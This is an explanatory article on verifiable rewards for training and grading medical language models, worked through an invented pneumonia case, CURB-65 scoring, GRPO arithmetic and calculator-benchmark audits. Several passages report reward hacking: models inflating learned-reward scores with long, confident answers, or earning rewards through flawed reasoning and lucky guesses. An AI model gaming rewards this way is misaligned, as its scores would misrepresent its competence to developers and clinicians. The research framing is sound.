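# Verifiable rewards for medical reasoning: which reasoning steps can be checked against a reference

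## How models are trained and graded on medical reasoning

Many large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write out their reasoning before they answer a clinical question. Developers train and test these models by comparing that reasoning with a reference, which is something already known, such as a score that a program can recompute, a radiologist's report, or a diagnosis that a later test confirmed. When a fixed procedure turns the comparison into a training score, researchers call that score a verifiable reward.

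Verifiable rewards suit some parts of a clinical argument much better than others, because some parts have no recorded right answer and others have several answers that a competent doctor could defend.

### A patient and a chain of thought

In an invented case, a 72-year-old woman comes to hospital with fever and breathlessness. Her chest radiograph shows an opacity (a pale patch where air-filled lung should look dark) in the right lower lobe. Her blood urea is 9 mmol/L, her respiratory rate is 24 breaths a minute, her blood pressure is 110/70 mmHg, and she is not confused. Someone asks a model what is wrong with her and what to do about it.

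The model would probably go through four steps. First it reads the image and reports the opacity, then it computes her CURB-65, a severity score for pneumonia. Next it argues that the opacity is more likely pneumonia than a collapsed lobe, which has lost its air and can look much the same on a radiograph. Finally, it decides whether to admit her and which antibiotic to start.

The CURB-65 score can be worked out by hand. *Association between the imbalance in peripheral lymphocyte subsets* lists the criteria, which give a patient one point each for new confusion, urea above 7 mmol/L, a respiratory rate of 30 or more, low blood pressure (systolic below 90 or diastolic of 60 or less) and an age of 65 or over. *CURB-65 for community-acquired pneumonia severity using severity index* classes a score of 0 or 1 as low risk, 2 as moderate and 3 to 5 as high. This patient scores 2, for her age and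 her urea, so she is at moderate risk. According to *The Usefulness of Confusion, Urea, Respiratory Rate, and Shock Index*, the British Thoracic Society recommends the score, and doctors can use it to help decide where to treat a patient and how intensively.

Researchers call a written sequence like this a chain of thought. In *Critique of impure reason*, a review of reasoning in medical language models, Sim and Chen (2025) say it breaks a problem into intermediate steps, but warn that the steps can still be wrong. A reasoning step is one claim in the chain. It may be a finding (an observation about the patient, such as the opacity or the raised urea), a value, an inference or a choice. Sim and Chen also distinguish the reasoning outcome (the conclusion) from the reasoning behaviour (the flow of logic that leads to it). They criticise most work on medical models for looking only at the outcome,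 typically measured as accuracy on licensing-exam questions.

### Rewards and verifiers

The oldest way to teach a model such chains is supervised fine-tuning. Someone supplies good answers to a set of questions, and the model trains on these pairs and learns to produce similar text. Reinforcement learning needs less supplied material because the model writes its own answers. A scoring procedure gives each answer a number, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable.

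In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare several answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which one they would prefer. Its predictions serve as the reward. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for a variant that keeps this training objective but replaces the reward model with a function that checks the answer. The reward is a fixed positive number if the answer is verified as correct and zero otherwise. The program or model that checks whether an output matches the reference is called the verifier.

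*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a reasoning model trained with simple rules. For mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a specified place, such as a box, so that a program could compare it with the known result. For programming, a compiler ran the model's code against prepared test cases. A second reward, with equal weight, went to answers that kept their reasoning inside designated tags. This reward checked only that the reasoning was present and in the right place, so the model could earn it even if the reasoning was full of errors.

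DeepSeek-AI did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because of reward hacking, in which a model under training can raise its reward without getting better at what the reward was meant to measure. If a reward model overrates long, confident answers, the model being trained will learn to write them. A rule that compares two numbers is much harder to exploit. The company acknowledged a limitation of this approach, since some tasks, such as writing, have no dependable rule.

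Developers grade a finished model with the same verifier, but they no longer update the model. The verifier marks the model's answers to questions held back from training, and the developers report the share that passed. Flawed references can therefore harm the model in training and also keep the test from detecting that harm.

### Learning from a group of answers

A reward of 1 means little by itself. If the model nearly always gets a question right, one more right answer is no news, and if it nearly always fails, a right answer is worth a lot. Reinforcement learning therefore works with the advantage, a measure of how much better an answer did than expected. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, estimates the expected reward with an extra network, usually about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) proposed a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization or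 GRPO, which samples several answers to one question and uses their average as the expectation. *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* (2026) calls it the current standard for training with verifiable rewards. The formula is short:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose the question is the patient's CURB-65 score, and the model answers four times: 2, 3, 1, 2. The reference is 2, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 1. Their mean is 0.5. Every reward lies 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is 0.5 too, and the advantages come out as +1, −1, −1, +1. Training then pushes up the probability of the text in the first and fourth answers and pushes down the other two. (This divides by four when computing the standard deviation, the convention in He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*. Dividing by three gives about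 ±0.87. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on this choice, though the signs stay the same.)

With one right answer in four, the mean reward falls to 0.25 and the standard deviation to about 0.43, so the right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58. Giving rare successes more weight is useful as long as the reference is right. If someone had mistakenly entered the patient's score as 3 instead of 2, then among the answers 2, 3, 1 and 2, the 3 would get +1.73, and training would make both correct answers less likely, along with the 1.

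When all four answers earn the same reward, each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. He and colleagues call this advantage collapse. It happens when questions are too hard or too easy for the model, and can happen even when the verifier grades every answer accurately. *DAPO* (2025), a recipe for this kind of training, discards these questions and samples more until the batch contains only questions with mixed results.

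GRPO also limits how far one update can move the model. It compares each token's probability under the new and old versions of the model, and stops crediting an increase once the ratio of new to old passes a ceiling. *DAPO* calculates that, with the common setting of 20 per cent, a token with a probability of 0.01 gets no credit for rising above 0.012. Useful behaviours that are rare in the model's output therefore become more common only slowly, however well they score.

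### Rewarding the answer or rewarding the steps

The reward in the CURB-65 example is an outcome reward, since it depends only on the final answer. GRPO applies the resulting advantage equally to every token the model wrote, including those in incorrect steps. One of the answers of 2 could come from a chain that gave the patient a point for her age, a point for breathing 24 times a minute, and no point for her urea. The total is correct, but her breathing rate should not earn a point, since the threshold is 30, and her urea should. The whole chain still gets +1. For a 72-year-old with the same breathing rate and a normal urea, the same faulty rule would give 2 when the correct score is 1.

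In earlier work on mathematics, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that checking only the final answer misgrades solutions that reach it by incorrect reasoning. The stakes are higher in medicine, because a model may apply the same unsound reasoning to its next patient. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (Murphy and Saenz, 2026) describes two models that choose the same action, one after gathering the findings that support it and the other by a lucky guess after a single question. An outcome reward based only on the action gives both models the same score.

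A process reward depends on the intermediate steps. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version of GRPO that marks each step and normalises the marks over all the steps in the group of answers. Suppose two answers have three steps each, with marks of 1, 0, 1 for the first and 0, 1, 0 for the second. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the first answer's marks become +1, −1, +1. Each token then receives the sum of the normalised marks for its own step and all later steps. In the first answer, the opening step gets +1, the wrong middle step gets −1 + 1 = 0, and the last step gets +1. Training therefore makes the wrong step neither more nor less likely, because the good step after it cancels the penalty. Marking steps gives finer feedback than marking whole answers, but it does not guarantee that each error is penalised.

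Obtaining labels for each step is the harder problem. Lightman and colleagues found no simple way to automate this even for mathematics, so they hired people to label each step as positive, negative or neutral. Neutral covered ambiguous steps, such as those that are technically valid but poor suggestions. Clinical reasoning would presumably contain many of these. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such human labels as reliable but expensive and hard to scale. The usual way to reduce the cost is to train a process reward model on a limited set of labels and use it to label the rest.

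That means relying on a learned scorer again, with the same weakness. *VeriGate* (2026) describes outcome rewards as sparse but hard to hack if the verifier is trustworthy, whereas process reward models give denser feedback but can be biased, poorly calibrated and open to hacking. This trade-off seems less severe for steps that have their own reference, since a program can recompute a CURB-65 score just as well in the middle of a reasoning chain as at the end.

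### Why mathematics and programming came first

In mathematics and programming, verifiers are easy to run and their results are hard to dispute. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, generalizes this: the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train a model to do it. Wei lists five properties that help: people agree on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check closely tracks real quality, and solutions can be ranked by how good they are. Karpathy's shorter list, in *Verifiability*, requires that the model can start afresh, make many attempts, and get an automatic score for each. Both are essays that report no measurements, but they explain the order in which the field has taken up different tasks.

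Much of the ease of checking answers automatically comes from work done beforehand. Wei notes that a competition problem is trivial to check once somebody has the answer key, and a program is trivial to check once somebody has written enough tests. *DAPO* went further and changed the questions themselves. Where an answer had the form (a + √b)/c, a language model rewrote the question to ask for a + b + c, because a program can compare whole numbers without parsing formulas. This kind of change is acceptable in a mathematics problem, but clinical questions are harder to change because the doctor needs the answer to the original question.

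### Where medicine fits badly

One of Wei's examples of a task that is hard to check is proposing a diet. Anyone can suggest eating bison and broccoli in a moment, but finding out whether it improves people's health would take years.

The patient with the opacity raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale, and a few others. Nobody sees her pneumonia directly. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a defining feature of medical work for AI systems, which have only indirect and incomplete evidence about the patient's condition, such as images and earlier reports. The doctors who write the references are in much the same position, because they also infer the diagnosis from evidence, sometimes from the same radiograph that the model is reading.

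*medR* (2026), which deals with rewards for choosing treatments from hospital records, observes that death or survival is the ultimate outcome but is known only at the end of a stay in intensive care, when it is hard to tell which of many decisions mattered. Developers also cannot test a reward by trying out treatments on patients. Karpathy's first condition fails completely here, because the woman of 72 gets one course of treatment and her record will never show how she would have done on another.

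Clinicians can also choose different first treatments for the same cancer patient and each defend the choice, as *Reinforcement Learning In Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning* (2026) points out. Hospital records show what the doctors did and what happened next, but do not necessarily label the reasoning in between. The paper treats verifiability as a matter of degree, depending on how clearly and reliably one can tell whether a model's behaviour meets the clinical criteria.

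Developers have mostly worked around these difficulties by choosing which questions to train on. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) cites several medical projects that train on closed-ended questions, whose answers a program can check directly. It notes that where a program cannot check the answer, the practical alternative has become a model judge, a language model that grades another model's output. Murphy and Saenz instead used simulated patients. Their simulator holds a hidden clinical state and a fixed value for each action, so it can score every decision exactly, and it can restart the same case as often as training requires. This kind of simulation leaves out patients' vague answers and disagreements between colleagues about a case.

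A real chart for the woman with the opacity would make some of the model's steps easier to check than others. A verifier could probably compare the model's reading of her film with a radiologist's report, and it could check the CURB-65 score against one calculated from her age and a few observations. The model's preferred explanation would have no reference if no later test settled whether the opacity was pneumonia or a collapsed lobe. A verifier could compare the model's choice of treatment with the prescription, but that shows only which antibiotic she received, not that the alternatives were worse.

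## What makes a reasoning step checkable

A program can check the 72-year-old woman's CURB-65 score, but it cannot check whether the model chose the best antibiotic for her. Difficulty does not explain this, since any medical student can name a reasonable antibiotic. The field has no agreed definition of a checkable step. The following is a working definition and does not come from a published source. A step is checkable if it meets three conditions:

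- Something settles the matter. A measurement, a rule or the state of the patient's body makes the claim right or wrong, whatever anyone thinks of it.
- A reference that is independent of the model records the answer.
- A fixed procedure can decide whether the step matches that reference.

For short, a checkable step needs a settling fact, a record and a procedure.

The closest published list of criteria is Wei's, but it requires only that everyone agree on what a good solution is, not that a fact settle whether the step is correct. This is a weaker requirement, because every doctor on a ward might agree that a patient has pneumonia and be wrong. The list also has no separate criterion for whether such a fact was recorded, and a missing record is often the only obstacle to checking a reasoning step about a patient.

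### Failing one condition at a time

Suppose the model writes that the woman's urea has risen since last month, but nobody tested her blood then. The claim is either true or false, because she had some level of urea in her blood last month, and a program could instantly compare that level with the current one if both were recorded. Nobody can check the step because there is no record of last month's level.

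Clinical inferences often lack a record too, since patient notes seldom include the reasoning behind a decision. *Baichuan-M1* (2025), a report on a medical language model, describes filling this gap with a model that identifies each decision and the evidence for it, then simulates an expert's reasoning. This may produce useful training text, but it would make a poor reference because the reasoning comes from a model rather than the physician. A second model may also agree with that reasoning only because the two models have similar biases.

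A step can also have a fact that settles it and a record of that fact, but no dependable procedure for checking the step against the record. For example, a radiologist might write "hazy density at the right base" where the model writes "patchy consolidation in the right lower lobe". A doctor might well accept these as the same observation, but a program that compares words would find little overlap. In *Reporting Practice Matters*, Jeong, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much the wording of the reference affects a score. They had a language model rewrite radiologists' reports in other common styles, such as one that condenses the normal findings. Radiologists then compared 480 pairs of original and rewritten reports and found that the clinical interpretation was unchanged in 98.8 per cent of them.

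The team then scored nine report-writing models against both versions. On one established metric, condensing the normal findings moved CheXOne from third place to first and Libra from first to second. The models' own reports had not changed, so the metric was partly measuring whether a model wrote in the same style as the radiologist.

No fact settles which antibiotic is correct. Suppose the hospital's guidance allows either of two drugs for moderate pneumonia, and the doctor prescribed one of them. The chart holds an independent record of that choice, and the two drug names are easy to compare. But a verifier would fail the model for naming the other drug, although nothing makes that answer wrong. This kind of failure is probably the easiest to miss, because the verifier is fast and consistent and so appears to be working perfectly.

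The CURB-65 score meets all three conditions, and so does each of the five decisions behind it. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) describes a reward, developed outside medicine, for chains made of such steps. The model writes its reasoning in a fixed format, so a program can pull out the separate claims by rule. The program then compares each claim with a rule, the output of a solver or another claim in the chain, and gives it a score *r* between 0 and 1. The reward is a weighted sum:

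reasoning reward = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_K r_K, where the weights add up to 1

The faulty chain reached the right CURB-65 score by giving a point for breathing rate instead of urea. It was right about age, confusion and blood pressure but wrong about the other two criteria. An outcome reward gives it full marks, while checking each criterion separately, with equal weights of 0.2, would give it 0.6. These checks don't use a model judge, which removes one way to hack the reward.

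### Nine types of step

The table below applies the conditions to the usual kinds of step in a clinical argument. The sorting is approximate and, like the definition, does not come from a published source.

| Type of step | In the woman's case | What settles it | What records it | How to match it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting a value | Her urea is 9 mmol/L | The laboratory's measurement | The chart | Compare number and unit |
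| Applying a scoring rule | Her CURB-65 is 2 | The published criteria | Her charted values, from which a program recomputes the score | Compare two whole numbers |
| Reading an image | There is an opacity in the right lower lobe | What the film shows, though borderline findings divide readers | The radiologist's report, which may leave things out | Compare findings across different wordings |
| Stating a medical fact | A collapsed lobe can look like pneumonia | Research evidence, which can change | Textbooks and guidelines | Find the passage and compare meanings |
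| Naming a diagnosis | She has pneumonia | The state of her lungs, if doctors agree on the criteria | A later test or, failing that, the discharge diagnosis | Compare names, allowing synonyms |
| Ranking alternatives | Pneumonia is more likely than collapse | The evidence at the time, often loosely | Seldom anything | Compare the order, if someone wrote one down |
| Choosing the next test | She needs a CT scan | Seldom anything, outside a simulator | The test her doctor ordered | Compare names |
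| Choosing treatment | Admit her and start a particular antibiotic | Allergies and the like rule some options out, but several may remain | The prescription | Compare names and doses |
| Giving advice | Come back if the breathlessness gets worse | Her wishes and circumstances, in part | Seldom anything | Someone has to judge it |

A reasoning step is checkable only if facts settle its correct answer, however easy the answers are to compare. Further down the table, fewer steps have such facts, though matching stays fairly easy almost to the bottom. *Beyond MedQA* (2025) observes that a numerical answer such as a drug dose is easy to compare with the correct one, while an open-ended question can have several correct answers in different styles. Even so, a charted dose is a reliable reference only if a formula or a strict rule determines it. Where a doctor could defend two doses, comparing the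 numbers is no better than comparing the drug names.

The last three rows differ from diagnosis because they involve what Cook, Stephenson and colleagues (2022), in *Management reasoning scripts*, call management reasoning, which covers decisions about treatment, further testing, follow-up and the use of limited resources. These decisions depend on the patient's preferences and situation as well as on clinical information, and Cook and colleagues note that they often have no single best solution. *Enhancing therapeutic reasoning* likewise contrasts treatment, which can depend on what the patient prefers, with diagnosis, which does not. For example, if the woman would much rather stay at home, that does not affect whether she has pneumonia, but it matters a good deal in deciding what her doctor should do.

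A simulator can provide a reference answer that is not available for real patients. Murphy and Saenz's simulator assigns a cost to each question and a value to each action, so a program can calculate the best sequence of questions exactly. The model's choice of next question can then be checked as readily as a CURB-65 score, although the reference answer depends on how well the designers chose the costs and values. Murphy and Saenz also accept that some properties, such as good communication and shared decision making, may need human judgement.

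A step that ranks possible diagnoses is hard to check against a single case because it is a claim about probability. If the claim is that pneumonia is more likely than lung collapse, one patient's final diagnosis cannot prove it right or wrong. If pneumonia turned out to be the cause in 70 of 100 similar patients, the ranking would have been right for all 100, including the 30 who had something else.

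### Checkable, true, supported, useful and used

A step is checkable if there is a means of checking it, whether or not the step is true. Checking "Her CURB-65 is 3" shows that it is false, but nobody can check "Her urea has risen since last month", even though it may well be true.

Researchers grade reasoning steps on several other properties, which Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) sort into four groups in their survey, *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*. A step is grounded if it is true to the information the model received. It is valid if it contains no errors, which often means that it follows from the earlier steps or at least does not contradict them. It is coherent if it uses only what the earlier steps have supplied, and it has utility if it helps the model reach the right answer.

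In the woman's case, a step can easily have one of these properties without the others. If the model opens with "she has pneumonia" before mentioning any findings, the claim may be true, and a later test may confirm it, but no earlier step supports it. "Her blood pressure is 110/70" is true and anyone with the chart can check it, but it doesn't help distinguish pneumonia from a collapsed lobe. In mathematics, too, a step can be useful without being sound. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a benchmark on which the share of right answers with flawed reasoning reached 51.8 per cent for olympiad-level problems.

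Support from earlier steps can be hard to check. The survey describes coherence as more subjective than the other criteria. In its example, from a set of science questions, one research group marked the step "a part of something is present in that something" as necessary and another marked it as unnecessary. The same disagreement seems likely in clinical writing, which contains many steps that a specialist would skip but a student would want to see.

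A model may also write a step without using it. It could compute the score of 2 correctly and then recommend admission for a reason it never wrote down. Some researchers call reasoning faithful when it accurately represents the process inside the model. The patient's chart can't show whether reasoning is faithful, so testing this requires experiments on the model itself.

### Four hard cases

In the first of these cases, the model reports that the woman's heart is enlarged, and the radiologist's report does not mention her heart. The film may well show whether it is enlarged, but the report cannot be used to check. A verifier that treats unmentioned findings as absent would mark this one as wrong.

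Radiology reports often don't mention a condition that the image shows. *VisualCheXbert* (Jain, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) used 500 chest X-ray studies that radiologists had labelled in two ways. Five radiologists looked at each image and voted on which conditions it showed, while another radiologist saw only the summary section of the original report. The image readers found an enlarged heart in 151 studies. In 101 of these, the label from the report was negative, which usually means the summary had not mentioned it. A radiologist who reviewed the disagreements found several causes. In intensive care, where patients are X-rayed repeatedly, reports often leave out an enlarged heart unless something has changed. Sometimes the finding appeared in the body of the report but not in the summary, and sometimes the report was mistaken.

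For lung opacity, the count was 100 out of 264, partly because the report reader had to mark only the most specific condition. A film with fluid in the lungs was therefore labeled for the fluid but not for the opacity it caused. A report can also count as abnormal when reviewers of the images find nothing. In *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (2019), this happened with 194 of 1,000 reports, while another 239 counted as normal although the reviewers disagreed.

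So a report can serve as a reference only for what it states, including explicit negatives such as "heart size normal". If the report doesn't mention the enlarged heart in the woman's film, that claim can't be checked against it, and a verifier should leave the claim unscored instead of marking it wrong.

Now suppose that the model argues from her fever, breathlessness and opacity to pneumonia, and a biopsy three weeks later shows lung cancer. In *Diagnostic discordance and differential diagnoses of community-acquired pneumonia in the emergency department*, Simon, Fuge and colleagues (2026) followed 1,385 patients whom emergency doctors in Hannover had diagnosed with pneumonia. Only 663 (48 per cent) still had that diagnosis at discharge, though the paper gives 52 per cent, apparently having swapped the two shares. Among the rest, 26 had a new or advancing lung cancer. The discharge diagnosis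 is an imperfect reference too, and the team concedes that relying on it may have exaggerated the disagreement. The usual criteria for pneumonia, which combine symptoms with a finding on a radiograph, are part of the problem. According to *Comparing clinical assessments of pneumonia to bronchoalveolar lavage results*, their specificity can be as low as 55 per cent, so nearly half of the patients without pneumonia could meet them.

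The model's sentence in this case makes two claims. The first is that she has pneumonia, which the biopsy shows was wrong, at least as the explanation of the opacity. The second is that the findings favour pneumonia, which concerns the evidence on the day she arrived and can't be settled by the biopsy. Zwaan and Singh (2015), in *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error*, note that the available information sometimes strongly supports a wrong diagnosis. They describe a patient with a cough and a temperature of 37.9 °C whose doctor diagnoses influenza. Two days later the patient returns with a higher fever, and an X-ray shows pneumonia. The doctor may have missed something at the first visit, or the pneumonia may not yet have been detectable.

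People who judge such cases after learning the outcome overestimate how likely it looked at the time, an error known as hindsight bias. A fair reference for the inference would therefore have to come from clinicians who had not seen the biopsy result, and even they might disagree about what counts as an error. *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* reports that no single definition of diagnostic error is generally accepted, although some researchers have moved from judging outcomes alone to looking for failures in the process.

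A reward that checks only the final diagnosis can reinforce a lucky guess. Suppose a model answers the same case four times. Three answers reason carefully to pneumonia, and the fourth diagnoses cancer after reading only the patient's age. If the reference is a biopsy that shows cancer, GRPO makes the guess more likely and the careful answers less likely. The verifier scores the diagnosis correctly but doesn't check whether anything supported it.

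In the last case, doctors dispute the criteria themselves. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and its definition has changed more than once since 1991. The original definition required at least two signs of general inflammation, known as the SIRS criteria. The 2016 definition requires at least two points on SOFA, a score for failing organs, and researchers published an updated score, SOFA-2, in 2025. *A Comparative Evaluation of SIRS, NEWS2, SOFA, and the Novel SOFA-2 Score* (Qin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) applied SIRS, SOFA and SOFA-2 to the same 516 patients with suspected infection. SIRS put 319 of them in the sepsis group, SOFA 269 and SOFA-2 249. The SIRS group was the largest, but it left out 37 patients who had sepsis by SOFA.

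Whether the woman with the opacity has sepsis may depend on the definition. If her fever is above 38 °C, it and her breathing rate of 24 give her two SIRS points, so she has sepsis by the 1991 definition. Her blood pressure and clear head add no SOFA points, so she does not have sepsis by the 2016 definition unless her oxygen level or blood tests add two. *Accuracy of the Identification and Prognosis Prediction of SOFA-Based Sepsis-3* states that no gold standard for sepsis exists. No fact therefore settles whether she has sepsis until someone names the criteria. The claim that she meets the 2016 criteria is about as checkable as her CURB-65 score, but it is narrower than the claim that she has sepsis.

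### Rewriting the question

If naming the criteria can make a diagnosis checkable, perhaps similar rewording could make every other step checkable too. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence for this view in *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*. They took prompts with no single right response, such as requests for creative writing, and paired a response that an existing dataset listed as preferred with one that it listed as rejected. The model had to pick the better response, and a simple rule checked its choice. Across seven open-ended benchmarks, their larger model averaged 3.29 points higher than the same model trained with a conventional reward model.

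This shows that a model can learn something useful from a rewritten question, but it is a different question from the original. Zhang and colleagues say that correctness is well defined within the multiple-choice question, even where the original prompt has no definite answer. The correct answer is now whichever response the dataset prefers, and that preference can be wrong or a matter of taste. The new task also exercises a different skill, choosing between responses rather than writing them. A model trained only on the choices gave much shorter responses than a conventionally trained one, so the team added back a small amount of ordinary training with a reward model.

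In two studies, models scored much lower on medical questions when the answer options were removed. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested fourteen models on medical exam questions with and without the options. Mean accuracy fell from 82.3 to 50.9 per cent without them, and the two models built for medicine had the largest drops. In *ROUNDS* (2026), which tested seven models on diagnosis, the average fell from 76.9 to 57.0 per cent. Some of the drop may come from questions that make little sense without their options, but choosing "pneumonia" from a list does not show that a model would have thought of it on its own.

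Developers who convert multiple-choice exam questions to open-answer ones generally select the questions first, because some questions cannot have a single answer without losing their meaning. The instructions in *Med-R³* (2025) allow a question only if its answer remains unique and unambiguous without the options. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar screen, which removes questions that depend on a missing image, ask for the least likely option, or cannot be answered from the question alone. It also treats choosing an option and producing an answer as separate tasks. *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs* (2024) likewise requires a definitive standard answer for every rewritten question.

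To make the question "Which antibiotic should this woman with pneumonia have?" checkable, we could instead ask "Which antibiotic did her doctor prescribe?" or "Which of these four drugs is on the hospital's list of permitted antibiotics?" Each of these has one answer, which can be checked against a record. Her doctor might use the second as a safety check, but neither answer shows which of two permitted drugs would be better for her.

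### Weak and strong verifiability

Three yes-or-no conditions may also be too simple, because *Reinforcement Learning In Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning* places rewards on a continuum from weakly to strongly verifiable. The study, from the University of California, San Francisco, scores a model against oncologists' documented decisions and calls verifiability in that work "inherently partial". A task is partially verifiable when a reference can settle some properties of the model's work but not its overall quality.

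The objection is correct, but the definition can accommodate it because a step can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree. The facts may settle only part of a choice, as when an allergy rules out one antibiotic and leaves two. Records range from a hurried note by a junior doctor to the vote of five radiologists or a biopsy. Procedures range from comparing two whole numbers to using a model to judge whether two paragraphs mean the same thing. Wei's essay gives an example of partial checkability. If the task is to name a Dutch footballer, a list of famous ones helps the checker, but a correct answer may not be on the list, and somebody then has to look it up. A guideline's list of antibiotics would help a verifier in the same limited way.

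On this view, the woman's CURB-65 score is strongly verifiable, the opacity on her film somewhat less so, and the advice to come back if she gets worse only weakly. The drawback of a single scale is that two steps can have the same rating for different reasons and need different remedies. Having more radiologists read the film would improve the record of the opacity, and a better matching program would handle differences in their wording. Neither would help with the two permitted antibiotics, because the record and the matching were already good.

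## Medical scores and calculations, which can be recomputed

Calculations such as the woman's CURB-65 score suit verifiable rewards better than almost anything else in medicine because they meet all three conditions for a checkable step. But a model can reach the right total through wrong reasoning, and auditors have found that the reference is often wrong.

### An answer key for 55 calculators

*MEDCALC-BENCH* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024), the best-known test of medical calculation, uses 55 popular calculators from MDCalc, a website where doctors work out scores and doses. Each of its 1,047 questions pairs a patient note with one value to calculate. Thirty-six of the calculators use an equation, such as one that estimates kidney function from a blood test, and 19 add up points for criteria, as CURB-65 does. For most equations, an answer passes if it is within 5 per cent of the reference.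 Point scores and dates must match exactly.

To produce the references, the team used GPT-3.5 to search more than 180,000 public patient notes for ones that suited each calculator, and GPT-4 to extract the values the calculator needed. Medical professionals checked and corrected these values, and scripts then applied the equation or added up the points. Twenty-one calculators still had no usable note, so the team created notes from templates for the ten that were equations and had clinicians write notes for the eleven that were point scores.

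The scripts do the same calculation every time, so a reference answer can be wrong for only three reasons, all of which occurred: the note did not suit the calculator, somebody misread the note, or the script contained a mistake.

### Right totals from wrong points

The faulty chain from earlier reached the woman's correct CURB-65 score of 2 by counting her breathing rate instead of her urea. It would pass even under MedCalc-Bench's exact-match rule for point scores. Five yes-or-no criteria allow 32 combinations, and ten of those add up to 2, though only one is right for her. A model that guessed each criterion at random would therefore pass almost a third of the time.

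Errors can offset each other in an equation too. High blood sugar draws water into the blood and dilutes the sodium there, so doctors sometimes correct the measured sodium upwards. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *From Scores to Steps*, describe a question about a man with a sodium of 127 mEq/L and a glucose of 527 mg/dL. The question named this formula:

corrected sodium = measured sodium + 0.024 × (glucose − 100)

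The correct formula for sodium adjusted for high glucose, 127 + 0.024 × (527 − 100), gives 137.2. The model calculated 127 + 0.016 × 527 instead, which gives 135.4. Its coefficient was too small, which lowered the result, but it also did not subtract 100 from the glucose level, which raised it. MedCalc-Bench accepts anything from 130.4 to 144.1 here, so the answer passed. This 5% margin is wide for sodium, because the normal range only runs from about 135 to 145. A model could report a clearly low level or one near the top of normal and still pass.

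### Four checks instead of one

Wang and colleagues proposed grading four things separately: the formula, the values extracted from the note, the arithmetic and the final answer. A case counts as correct only if all four pass. They also defined two measures that show where a model goes wrong:

conditional correctness of a step = P(the step is correct, given that all earlier steps are correct)

first-error rate of a step = P(all earlier steps are correct and this one is wrong, given that the case fails)

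Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It uses the right formula in 80, also extracts the right values in 60 of those, gets the arithmetic right in 54 of those, and ends with the right answer in 50. The conditional correctness of extraction is 60 ÷ 80, or 75 per cent. Of the 50 cases that fail, 20 first go wrong at extraction, so its first-error rate is 40 per cent.

The team used these measures on its own system, which looks up the formula and runs code for the arithmetic. With a small Llama model, the system got 64.7 per cent of cases right. Without the lookup, accuracy fell to 25.6 per cent and the formula's first-error rate rose from 21 to 72 per cent. A developer who saw only the fall in accuracy would not have known which part to repair.

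Under the four checks, the accuracy of GPT-4o, now an old model, fell from 62.7 to 43.6 per cent. Some of this 19-point drop may not be due to faulty reasoning, because the new scheme also narrowed the margin of error for the final number. An answer with two decimal places now had to be right to within 0.005. It is unclear how strictly the grader applied this margin, since its printed instructions also allow reasonable rounding.

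A model judge makes all four comparisons. The team fixed the reference material in advance, along with the rule that every check must pass. To test the judge's reliability, two medical experts and two students from related fields marked the same steps in 46 questions from five of the calculators. The table shows how often the judge agreed with the experts and how often the experts agreed with each other.

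| Check | What the judge has to compare with | Judge and experts agree | Experts agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | A library of the 55 correct formulas | 90.2% | 84.8% |
| Extracted values | The values recorded in the dataset | 78.3% | 84.8% |
| Arithmetic | Nothing, only the model's own working | 88.1% | 89.1% |
| Final answer | The reference answer | 97.8% | 95.7% |

The judge did worst on extraction, where it has to decide whether two descriptions of a patient mean the same thing. The high figure for the final answer is weaker evidence than it looks, because the annotators were told that this answer had already been checked and that they need not recheck its precision. With 46 questions, one disagreement changes a figure by about two percentage points.

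It seems odd to use a language model to check the arithmetic, since a program would give a single figure. When the team removed the code from its system and had three models judge the written calculations, the conditional correctness of the arithmetic was 76.5, 87.0 or 96.4 per cent, depending on the judge.

### Audits that a program can run

A program can do part of the grading if the model writes its reasoning in a machine-readable form. In *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited*, Leng, Cohen and colleagues (2025) trained a small model (7 billion parameters) to write each step in a notation that looks like Python. Every step has a name, inputs and outputs. The steps don't run as code, but a short query can count and compare them.

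The team tried this on a cleaned version of MedCalc-Bench, supplied the rule or formula in the prompt, and wrote the audits by hand. One audit checks that the model evaluated each rule it had listed, and another adds up the points again.

On the point scores, two kinds of failure helped to predict a wrong answer. Fourteen per cent of the chains failed the audit that checks for one evaluation per rule, and 21 per cent of those reached the right answer, against 47 per cent of the chains that passed. The sum was wrong in 20 per cent of the chains, and 26 per cent of those reached the right answer, against 48 per cent of the chains without a wrong sum.

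For the equations, by contrast, the arithmetic failed its audit in 49 per cent of chains, but accuracy was 84 per cent when it failed and 83 per cent when it passed. The audit required exact equality, whereas the benchmark tolerates small deviations, so most of the failures were presumably harmless rounding. A process reward that penalised every failed audit would often penalise errors that make no difference to accuracy.

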